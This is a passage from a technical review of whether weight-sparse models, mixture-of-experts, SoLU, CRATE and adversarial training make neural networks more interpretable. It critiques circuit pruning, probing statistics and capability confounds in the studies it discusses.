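Circuit size is meant to measure how compactly a model does a task. But if pruning can assemble a new mechanism from parts of the model, circuit size measures how compactly some mechanism built from those parts can do the task. A small circuit could then be easy to understand without explaining how the original model does the task.

This could also bias the comparison between designs. Drori's sparse models were 8 to 32 times wider than the dense one, so pruning had many more nodes to choose from. A small circuit may be easier to find by chance in a wide model, even if that model is no easier to understand. Running the nonsense task on both designs would help test this, much as Hewitt and Liang's control task does for probes. If the dense model also needed many times more nodes than the sparse ones for the nonsense task, the difference in circuit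 size would be weak evidence of how either model normally works.

Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because disturbing a network should harm its performance far more often than help it. That is probably true of a random set of nodes, but pruning searches huge numbers of sets for one that works, so it can find the rare exceptions. A commenter on Drori's post reported a similar problem in other research, where the effects of removing different nodes cancelled out in the way needed to produce the right answer.

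Pruning can also benefit from normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. A few nodes may contribute only weakly to the right answer in the full model, but after pruning removes most of the other activity, normalisation amplifies their contribution. When Drori prevented this by fixing the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model and worse in another, so fixing the scale doesn't fully solve the problem.

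Some evidence suggests that the circuits are faithful to the full model. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the full model, its performance on the task collapsed. The nodes therefore matter, though they could still play a different role in the full model. The bracket-counting circuit passed a harder test. It appeared to average a signal over the whole text, so the researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the *full* model close a nested list wrongly. An unfaithful circuit would be unlikely to lead to a correct prediction like that. But this was one circuit that they had studied closely, and the score averages over many that nobody has checked this way.

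Drori's choice of ablation may also have made the circuits less faithful. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes instead of about 10. Drori suspects in hindsight that those larger circuits would have been more faithful.

Drori's experiments found a fault in the pruning, not in the models, so Drori doesn't conclude that sparse training has failed. A sparse model might still have simpler mechanisms than a dense one, and a better method might show this more clearly. Drori proposes developing a measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. The commenter suggested changing the pruning so that an adversary chooses which of the unwanted nodes to remove. A circuit would then have to work under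 the most damaging choice, so it couldn't depend on a lucky combination.

### Rankings that depend on the extraction

Even without outright failures, the result can depend on the details of the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Some models were dense, and others had 25% to 90% of their weights set to zero. All had the same architecture, with about 416 million total parameters, and trained on 5 billion tokens before a further stage of reinforcement learning. This is close to a comparison at equal compute, but the paper averages its main circuit sizes over all sparsity levels, so it doesn't show whether sparse models had smaller circuits.

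Comparisons of circuit size at equal loss can depend on the loss chosen. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning by the size of the resulting circuits. With one of their extraction methods, the ranking changed when they raised the permitted task loss from 0.04 to 0.08. Gao and colleagues' ratio was stable over a wide range of target losses, which makes it more convincing than a result at a single threshold.

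Claims that two models share a circuit were even less reliable. Sheng and Fu listed the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero, then divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was 0.67 on problems that both models solved. But many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke ties in the same order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03.

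Their results also suggest that weaker models don't always have smaller circuits. The preparation that produced the best accuracy on multi-step proofs also produced the smallest circuits by their most compact definition. If the same holds for Gao and colleagues' tasks, a dense baseline that is too weak could make the sparse design look better than it is.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove a single weight from the full, unpruned model and find where in a large sample of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short rules, as Python functions, for when the weight matters. For example, one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

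To test a rule $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

$$\text{recovery}(f) = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_f}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. They also test the opposite rule, "not $f$", which should repair almost none of the damage, and use the worse of the two results:

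$$\text{score}(f) = \min\{\text{recovery}(f),\ 1 - \text{recovery}(\text{not } f)\}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 3.001, while restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 3.009. These recover 0.9 and 0.1 of the increase, so the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The coverage limit excludes rules that apply everywhere, which would score a perfect 1 but explain nothing. Under this limit, a random rule would score at most about 0.5.

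The researchers generate about 100 rules per weight, so some could do well by luck. They therefore retest the best one on new text. The strictest test uses ten new samples and requires a weight to pass reliably:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
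| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights tested.)

The gap widens as the test gets stricter. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same. This is useful evidence for sparse training because Drori's objection doesn't apply. The test leaves the rest of the model intact and covers text like the model's training data instead of one narrow task. But it shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes.

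The study has two dense controls but doesn't show that either has the same loss as a sparse model. It reports losses only for the two sparse models, 2.34 on Python code and 2.98 on stories. One control, Pythia, trained on different text, so its loss wouldn't be comparable anyway. Drori's dense and sparse models are a better pair because they trained on the same stories, but they differ in width. The dense model is 128 units wide. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the sparse one as about 98% sparse, which fits only the 1,024-unit model in Drori's list. The difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is therefore another raw difference, and a dense model with the sparse model's loss might score higher or lower than 1.5%.

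The test may also favour sparse models because their individual weights tend to have larger effects. Removing one weight from a dense model often changes the loss so little that random variation in the text can determine whether a rule passes. For Pythia, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights persisted across text samples, compared with 85% to 90% for the sparse models. Comparing weights with similar effects on the loss reduces this problem. The sparse models still did better in that comparison, but the dense models had very few weights with large effects.

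## Sparse activations and mixture-of-experts architectures

Weight-sparse training removes most of the connections between neurons. Other designs keep the connections but reduce how much of the network is active on any one token, in the hope that features will share neurons less often. Some of these designs predict as well as ordinary models and others worse, so they are useful for judging how much a capability gap affects comparisons of interpretability.

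### Softmax linear units

An early attempt changed a single step of the transformer. Each neuron's input passes through an activation function, and the usual one, GeLU, treats every neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

where softmax converts a layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest. A large input to one neuron therefore reduces the output of the others. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that sits on one neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

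On its own, this change made models predict as badly as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding an extra normalisation step, called a LayerNorm, after the new function almost completely fixed the problem. Elhage and colleagues trained models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters with and without the change, keeping all other settings the same. Each new model predicted as well as an ordinary one between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, usually a difference in loss of at most 0.01 nats. Training slowed by less than 1%. The two designs were therefore matched on parameters, compute and loss at once, which is rare in this field.

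Some of the researchers then judged 60 neurons from each of ten models, without knowing which design a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading the passages that activated it most, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons per design, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. In the 64-layer model the share rose from 33% to 42%, but with 60 neurons per design the standard error is about 9 points, so the true gain could be zero.

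In the same experiment, about a third of the ordinary models' neurons were interpretable at every size tested, although loss fell from about 3 nats in the smallest models to 1.6 in the largest. By this measure, interpretability barely changed with capability, so even a large capability gap would have contributed little to the result.

### Features hidden by the rescaling

The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have restored superposition. When a feature is spread over many neurons, the new activation function shrinks it, but if nothing else is active, the LayerNorm scales it back up. The part of the softmax that makes the shares add up to 1 has no effect on the model's output, because

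$$\text{LN}(x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x}).$$

A model with the simpler function on the right, which treats each neuron separately, would make exactly the same predictions. But someone inspecting its neurons before the LayerNorm would see different activations and might give it a different interpretability score.

Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fit this description. After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weaker activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" or "right". The check was informal and the sorting was not blinded, but the result is what we would expect if the model stores other features in small activations. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the design makes some features easier to find and others harder, but still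 considered it an improvement overall.

They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the score and no longer thought it was a good guide for experiments on architecture. The score covers only a neuron's strongest activations, and a neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things otherwise. Matching the loss so closely rules out a capability gap, but it can't correct a score that misses some of the features a neuron responds to.

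### CRATE and GPT-2 at five depths

CRATE, the design with the reported 103% gain, has a capability gap. It builds sparse coding into the network: each layer rewrites its activations as a combination of dictionary entries, as a sparse autoencoder does for a trained model. These entries serve as CRATE's neurons. CRATE has fewer parameters than GPT-2 at the same depth because it uses one matrix instead of three in attention, and one instead of two in the neuron block.

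Bai and Ma measured simulation scores, the correlations between guessed and actual activations, and multiplied them by 100. They used three versions. "Top-and-random" tests five of the neuron's strongest passages and five random ones, "random-only" tests just the random ones, and a version from Anthropic uses much shorter passages. In each pair below, CRATE comes first:

| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Loss | Top-and-random | Random-only | Short passages |
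|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 / 6.6 | 4.06 / 3.83 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 3.55 / 3.23 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 3.46 / 3.11 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 55.9 / 81.1 | plotted only | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 81.2 / 123.6 | 2.29 / plotted only | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

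CRATE has lower interpretability scores than GPT-2 with one layer, where it also predicts worse, and higher scores at every other depth. The headline 103% gain is in the random-only score at six layers, which is 6.36 for CRATE and 3.14 for GPT-2. As correlations, these scores are 0.064 and 0.031, so the explanations account for less than 1% of the variance in activations for either model. The same score rises by 515% at three layers. These percentages are large mainly because GPT-2's scores are close to zero. At 12 layers, the largest size tested, CRATE's gains on the three scores are 7%, 92% and 3%.

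### What GPT-2 would score at CRATE's loss

The decomposition requires the score of a GPT-2 model that predicts only as well as CRATE. The table allows a rough estimate for the two- and three-layer models, whose losses lie between those of the one-layer and two-layer GPT-2. For the two-layer CRATE, with a loss of 3.55, linear interpolation of the top-and-random score gives

$$4.2 + \frac{3.55 - 3.23}{3.83 - 3.23} \times (8.8 - 4.2) = 6.65.$$

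CRATE scored 8.05, so the design effect is 1.40, and the other 2.45 points of the raw gain are the capability part. The same calculation for every score gives:

| Model and score | Raw gain | Capability part | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, top-and-random | 3.85 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| 2 layers, random-only | 5.00 | 3.71 | 1.29 |
| 2 layers, short passages | 1.15 | 2.13 | −0.98 |
| 3 layers, top-and-random | 5.53 | 2.39 | 3.14 |
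| 3 layers, random-only | 7.06 | 3.24 | 3.82 |
| 3 layers, short passages | 2.03 | 2.53 | −0.50 |

On the first two scores, the lower capability accounts for between 43% and 74% of the gain. On short passages, it accounts for the entire gain, and the design effect is slightly negative. These figures are rough because the baseline curve is a straight line between two models, each trained once. Those models differ in depth as well as loss, and neurons in a one-layer network may be unusually easy to explain, so a two-layer GPT-2 stopped early might have a different score at the same loss.

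The comparison also depends on the judge, the model that predicts activations. When Bai and Ma replaced their 7-billion-parameter judge with a 70-billion-parameter one, CRATE's raw lead on the top-and-random score fell from 3.4 points to 0.15 at two layers, and from 4.6 to 1.6 at three. By the same interpolation, both design effects become negative (−3.2 and −1.4). At six layers, the lead stayed at about 2.7 points. Bai and Ma say the larger judge doesn't affect their essential conclusions, which fits the six-layer result better than the other two.

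The headline result is less vulnerable to the capability objection. The weaker three-layer GPT-2 has a random-only score of 1.37, compared with 3.14 for the six-layer GPT-2. A GPT-2 with the same loss as the six-layer CRATE would probably fall between those sizes and score no higher than 3.14. If so, the raw gain doesn't overstate the effect of the design. However, the three-layer model has about 7 million parameters and the six-layer model has 81 million, and nobody has measured scores between those sizes.

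### An earlier checkpoint of CRATE

CRATE might be easier to interpret because it is a worse model, so Bai and Ma scored the 12-layer version halfway through training and again at the end. After 79 billion tokens, it had a loss of 2.38 and an average top-and-random interpretability score of 6.6. After 158 billion, the loss was 2.29 and the score was 6.8. The worse checkpoint was slightly less interpretable, so they concluded that sacrificing performance doesn't necessarily improve the score. They also noted that the two-layer CRATE predicts better than the one-layer version and scores much higher on interpretability.

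Both comparisons measure the slope of CRATE's curve, but the part due to capability depends on the slope of GPT-2's. In small models, the two slopes have opposite signs. Going from one layer to two, CRATE's top-and-random score rises from 3.9 to 8.05, while GPT-2's falls from 8.8 to 4.2. The right control would have been an earlier GPT-2 checkpoint with a loss of 2.29, scored the same way. Bai and Ma trained their own GPT-2 models, so this might have required no new training if they had saved the checkpoints.

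CRATE's slope is still useful for comparing the designs at GPT-2's loss rather than at CRATE's. If CRATE becomes more interpretable as it improves, a version that predicts as well as GPT-2 would lead GPT-2 by more than the raw difference. But a rise of 0.2 points is weak evidence of a slope. Four of the eleven layers scored higher at the earlier checkpoint, and a single layer accounts for more than half of the total rise.

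### Equal parameters, unequal depth and compute

To check whether CRATE's smaller size explains the gain, Bai and Ma also compared the 12-layer CRATE, which has 81.2 million parameters, with the six-layer GPT-2, which has 81.1 million. CRATE scored higher on all three measures (6.8 against 5.4, 5.12 against 3.14, and 8.88 against 8.52).

The matched models still differ considerably. CRATE has twice as many layers as GPT-2 and trained on 160 billion tokens, compared with GPT-2's 100 billion. It also reuses its parameters. In the published code, each CRATE neuron block multiplies by the same matrix five times per token, while each GPT-2 block uses each of its two matrices once. Based on a count of matrix multiplications, the 12-layer CRATE does about 2.4 times as much arithmetic per token as the six-layer GPT-2, and nearly four times as much over all of training.

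GPT-2's scores show that these differences could matter. Going from 6 to 12 layers, with the same increase in tokens, raised its top-and-random score from 5.4 to 6.34. That gain is about two-thirds of CRATE's 1.4-point lead over the smaller GPT-2, although the larger GPT-2 also has more parameters. But GPT-2's random-only score falls from 3.14 to 2.67 as it grows, so extra depth and training can't easily explain CRATE's 5.12.

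The random-only score may also favour CRATE because it can exclude GPT-2 neurons that are rarely active. Although CRATE was designed for sparsity, the activations that Bai and Ma measured in it are denser than GPT-2's, meaning that more of them are nonzero. The score uses five random passages of 64 tokens, or 320 in all. A neuron active on one token in a thousand has a 73% chance of being inactive on all of them, which leaves its correlation undefined. Bai and Ma left such GPT-2 neurons out of their score distributions for the 12-layer models. A neuron that responds only to one rare thing would often be among them, so the test may exclude some of GPT-2's clearest neurons. Testing each neuron on a sample with enough active tokens, not just those that activate it most strongly, would avoid this.

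### Why routing might reduce superposition

In a mixture-of-experts model, whole groups of neurons are inactive on most tokens. If the router gives expert $i$ a weight $g_i$, which is zero for all but a few of the layer's $N$ experts, the layer's output for an input $x$ is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Features that are stored in different experts don't interfere when only one of those experts is active. A network could therefore store many rare features without packing them all into the same space.

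Some researchers build mixture-of-experts models specifically to be interpretable. MoE-X uses wide experts and a router that takes sparsity into account, and Monet uses very many experts so that people can edit the model's abilities by controlling which experts are active. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the basic idea in toy networks that compress and rebuild 100 artificial features. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions, and the mixture-of-experts networks divided the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

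The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and so had the most superposition. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts grew. But the dense network also had lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by roughly 0.03 to 0.08, which Chaudhari and colleagues attribute to its superposition. The models are matched on total parameters but not on loss, so part of the difference in superposition could reflect a difference in capability. Chaudhari and colleagues nevertheless suggest in their abstract that sparse routing may make models more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". The gap in loss did shrink as the number of experts grew.

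The result of matching the losses might depend on how the researchers weakened the dense network. Narrowing it would probably make it pack its features more tightly, while penalizing superposition would make it pack them less tightly.

Chaudhari and colleagues also ran smaller experiments, with two or three features, in which they matched active parameters instead, so each expert was as large as the whole dense network. Average loss fell as they added experts, and superposition generally fell too. The mixture-of-experts networks therefore had less superposition both when their loss was higher than the dense network's and when it was lower. The difference in loss is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable. Less superposition also doesn't guarantee clearer neurons, because each feature can still be spread over several neurons, and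 the toy experiments didn't test whether this happened.

### Experts and dense layers in 12 language models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used k-sparse probing to examine neurons directly in six dense and six mixture-of-experts language models. They tested 58 concepts, such as nouns, LaTeX subscripts, function calls in code and words in capitals. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. They trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons at a time in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixture-of-experts models, then reported the best result for each concept.

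Probes that used a single neuron often had nearly perfect F1 scores on the mixture-of-experts models and did clearly worse on the dense ones. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Scores were also higher for models that activate a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of its eight experts on each token, had noticeably lower scores than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

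The models were mostly matched on active parameters, so the mixture-of-experts models had more parameters in total. This usually lowers their loss, as Wael found in small models. Unlike CRATE, the mixture-of-experts design is therefore probably the more capable one in its comparison. Probing for the best neuron also tends to favour larger models, at least in the Pythia family, so part of the gap could come from total size.

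To test whether total parameters explain the difference, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion per token, with the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all of its roughly 7 billion. OLMoE still scored higher on interpretability, which is good evidence against that explanation. However, its neurons are smaller and more numerous. OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons (16 layers with 64 experts of 1,024 each), while OLMo-7B has about 352,000 (32 layers of 11,008). With three times as many neurons, OLMoE has more room to represent each concept with its own neuron.

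The comparison also doesn't control for training tokens or loss. OLMoE and OLMo-7B come from separate training runs, and a difference in either could raise or lower the scores in ways we can't predict. Researchers could test this by probing several checkpoints of OLMo-7B. If its single-neuron scores hardly change as its loss falls, a moderate difference in loss between the two models wouldn't matter much.

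### Probing only the tokens an expert receives

Herbst and colleagues trained each expert's probe only on tokens that the router had sent to that expert, to measure how the expert represents a concept after the router's initial sorting. The dense models had no such filter, so their probes had to separate the concept from a much more varied set of tokens.

Filtering can also raise F1 without improving any neuron. The original 5,000 tokens are balanced, so a probe that labels every token as an example of the concept has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, the same useless probe has an F1 of 0.97. It would also score about as well with one neuron as with 64, a pattern that Herbst and colleagues interpret as a sign of monosemantic neurons. The paper doesn't describe rebalancing the tokens after filtering.

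We don't know how often this happened. Most of the experts described in detail receive a fairly ordinary mix of tokens, which is evidence against it happening often. But the reported score comes from the best expert for each concept, so one expert with an unbalanced mix is enough to affect the score.

A high score within an expert may also cover only a small part of a concept. If an expert receives a tenth of all LaTeX subscripts and one of its neurons identifies them perfectly, that neuron's F1 is 1, even though it never responds to the other nine tenths. A fairer test would count those as misses. Alternatively, researchers could probe OLMo-7B on the same tokens that OLMoE's chosen expert received. If the dense model's neurons then scored equally well, the router's sorting would explain the gap between the models.

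### The best of 32 and the best of 1,024

Comparing models by their best-scoring unit favours the model with more units. Herbst and colleagues searched 32 layers in OLMo-7B and 1,024 experts in OLMoE. If scores varied only by chance and followed a normal distribution, the best of 32 would on average be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2.

Researchers can search for the best layer or expert on one dataset without biasing its final score if they then score it on fresh data. Herbst and colleagues held out a quarter of the tokens for testing, so the probes couldn't benefit from memorising their training examples. But they seem to have picked the best layer or expert by its score on those same test tokens. They describe no third set for making that choice, so the score of the selected layer or expert includes any luck that led to its selection.

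Experts also have noisier scores because fewer tokens reach them. Suppose that every probe in every model is equally good and is right 90% of the time. A dense layer is tested on 1,250 tokens, which gives a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. An OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the tokens on average, so it is tested on about 156, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The table shows how far above 90% the best unit would score by luck alone:

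| Model | Units searched | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Test tokens per unit | Gain from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 32 | 2.1 | 1,250 | 1.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 2.8 | 312 | 4.5 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 3.2 | 156 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3.7 | 78 | 9.8 |

(The gains are slightly smaller than the standard error times the expected maximum because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

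OLMoE would appear to beat OLMo-7B by about 5 points even though all units in both models are equally good. Sparser routing would also seem to make neurons clearer, because it usually comes with more experts and fewer tokens per expert. Herbst and colleagues report this trend.

These figures exaggerate the likely bias. In a real model, only a few experts recognise a given concept well, so there are fewer close competitors that could score highest by luck. Some of the advantage from searching more units is also real, since a model with 1,024 varied experts may contain a better detector for subscripts than one with 32 layers. Herbst and colleagues say that they wanted the upper bound for each architecture, which is a sensible measure for someone who needs a single good detector. But the upper bound is weak evidence about the typical neuron, which could be no clearer than in a dense model.

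Researchers could fix this without training new language models. They could choose the layer or expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, require a minimum number of test tokens, and repeat the whole search with shuffled labels. Reporting the average score over all units, as well as the best score, would show whether sparse routing makes neurons more interpretable in general.

### Explaining whole experts

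Herbst and colleagues also tried to explain each expert as a single unit. A language model wrote a short description of an expert from the passages where it had the largest effect, then used the description to distinguish new passages where that expert had a large effect from passages where other experts were active. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes terms from role-playing games. A dense layer is active on every token, so ordinary models have no equivalent score, and the design effect can't be calculated.

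They then wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the matching expert was among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. But OLMoE activates only eight experts per layer on each token, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% under random routing. The descriptions seem to predict when an expert is active, but the cases where the expert contributed more than any other are better evidence that it does what its description says.

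## Training methods that are said to make models more interpretable

Researchers can also train the same architecture with two different methods. The resulting networks have the same number of neurons and parameters, which removes several of the differences that complicate comparisons between architectures. Their accuracy can still differ, sometimes by a lot.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to lower its loss $L$ on training images. Adversarial training first changes each image $x$ by the small perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image:

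$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, reported that adversarial training makes a network's gradients easier to recognise. The gradient shows how much the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. When displayed as a picture, an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, but an adversarially trained network's gradient shows edges and other visible features. They described these experiments as only exploratory.

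Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found something similar in the activations just before the output. They adjusted the pixels of one image until its activations nearly matched those of a second image. The result looked like the second image when they used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but still looked like the first when they used an ordinary one. In the adversarially trained network, they could also produce a recognisable picture of what a neuron detects by only maximising its activation. Ordinary networks need extra constraints on the image and even then give poor results.

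The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was much less accurate than the ordinary one, scoring 57.9% on ImageNet against 76.1%. On an easier version with nine broad classes, it scored 92.4% against 98.0%. Engstrom and colleagues also tested an ordinary VGG16, an older design known for clearer visualisations, but its accuracy of 73.4% was still far higher than the adversarially trained network's. They did not test an ordinary network with an accuracy of about 58%.

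Some of the lost accuracy may be unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each weakly related to it. A classifier that averages the weak features can be over 99% accurate, but an adversary can reverse the average by shifting each of them slightly. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with error rate $e$ on normal inputs has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$ under attack. With $p = 0.95$ and $e = 0.01$, that is 19%. A classifier that resists the attack has to ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%. If photographs are like this, the accuracy loss is a mediator, because training removes useful features that people can't see.

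### Adversarial training at similar accuracy

The networks that Tsipras and colleagues trained on handwritten digits allow a comparison at nearly equal accuracy. With their default setting for one type of attack, accuracy was 99.24% after adversarial training and 99.31% after ordinary training. Gradients still looked clearer after adversarial training. But accuracy this close to 100% could hide a larger difference in loss, and the gap in accuracy was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at 88.4% after adversarial training and 92.2% after ordinary training.

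They also found that adversarial training raised accuracy on digits when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many. At some training set size in between, adversarial and standard training should be equally accurate with the same data and architecture, and that would be a good size at which to compare them.

The best evidence on gradients comes from varying the strength of the training. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) compared each classifier's gradient with the change an image generator would make to the picture to make it more typical of its class. A separate network scored how similar the two looked. On CIFAR-10, they used three training methods that make a network less sensitive to small changes, with ten seeds each. As they strengthened the training, the similarity rose, peaked while the networks were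 still accurate, and then fell along with accuracy. If low accuracy made gradients recognisable, the least accurate networks should have had the most recognisable gradients.

Srinivas and colleagues start their explanation from the penalty that one of these methods adds to the loss, $\lambda\|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$, which discourages the output $f$ from changing when the image does. Some changes turn one plausible photograph into another, while others only add noise that real photographs don't contain. A classifier needs to respond to some of the plausible changes, but it can ignore the noise without losing accuracy. Mild training therefore removes the response to noise first, which leaves a recognisable gradient. Stronger training also suppresses the useful responses, and accuracy drops. They confirmed the pattern in experiments but did not prove that it must occur in deep networks.

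Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, provide data for a rough baseline curve, though not for an interpretability score. They showed networks images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among the answers that matched either object, they counted how many followed the shape:

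| Architecture | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Shape, ordinary | Shape, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.8% | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 43.6% | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 22.2% | 70.4% |

The ordinary AlexNet is about as accurate as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 but follows shape far less often. Interpolating between the ordinary AlexNet and GoogLeNet to match the adversarially trained network's accuracy of 57.9% gives an estimate of 26.3% for how often an ordinary network would follow shape. The two ResNet-50s differ by 48 points, and about 44 of those points remain at equal accuracy. The interpolation mixes architectures, but this hardly matters because the ordinary networks' scores vary so little.

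There is weaker evidence that adversarial training makes individual neurons easier to understand. Chen and colleagues found that neurons shifted from detecting objects towards detecting textures and colours, and that each responded to fewer types of input. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 ranked below the ordinary one on the machine score that Zimmermann and colleagues developed. A review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), noted that claims about alignment with human vision rested mostly on visualisations and that an in-depth study was still missing. Adversarial training does seem to make gradients more recognisable at equal accuracy, but it doesn't improve every interpretability score.

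### Dropout, batch normalisation and training length

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to score neurons against a fixed list of concepts. The researchers used a set of images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each colour, texture, object or scene. For each unit $k$, they marked the set of pixels $M_k$ where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared this with the set $L_c$ of pixels labelled with concept $c$:

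$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 200, and 30 are in both sets, the score is $30/270 = 0.11$. A unit counts as interpretable if its best score passes a low threshold, such as 0.05.

They then changed the training of an AlexNet that recognises scenes. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Without it, more units detected textures and fewer detected objects. Batch normalisation, a form of rescaling that makes training faster and more stable, significantly reduced the number of interpretable units.

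In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), adding batch normalisation to a network left its accuracy about the same but reduced the information its single units carried about the class, so lower capability probably doesn't explain the reduction. Dropping half the channels of one layer during training also reduced this information, but it lowered accuracy by 2%, so the networks in that comparison differ slightly in capability.

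*Network Dissection* suggests that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its internal axes during training. Suppose a layer's activations $h$ become $Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation, and the next layer's weights change from $W$ to $WQ^{-1}$. The next layer receives exactly the same input as before, since

$$WQ^{-1}(Qh) = Wh,$$

but each unit is now a mixture of several old ones. An interpretability score can therefore collapse without any change in what the network predicts. The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), draws the practical lesson that a representation's usefulness for classification isn't the only property worth measuring.

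The effect of training length depends on the score. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps (2.56 million images), so stopping earlier would make the network look less interpretable. But a ResNet-50's machine score peaked after one epoch and then declined. *Network Dissection* counts units that match labelled concepts, many of them objects, whereas the machine score can also be high for simple detectors that have no label.

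### Removing weights from a trained network

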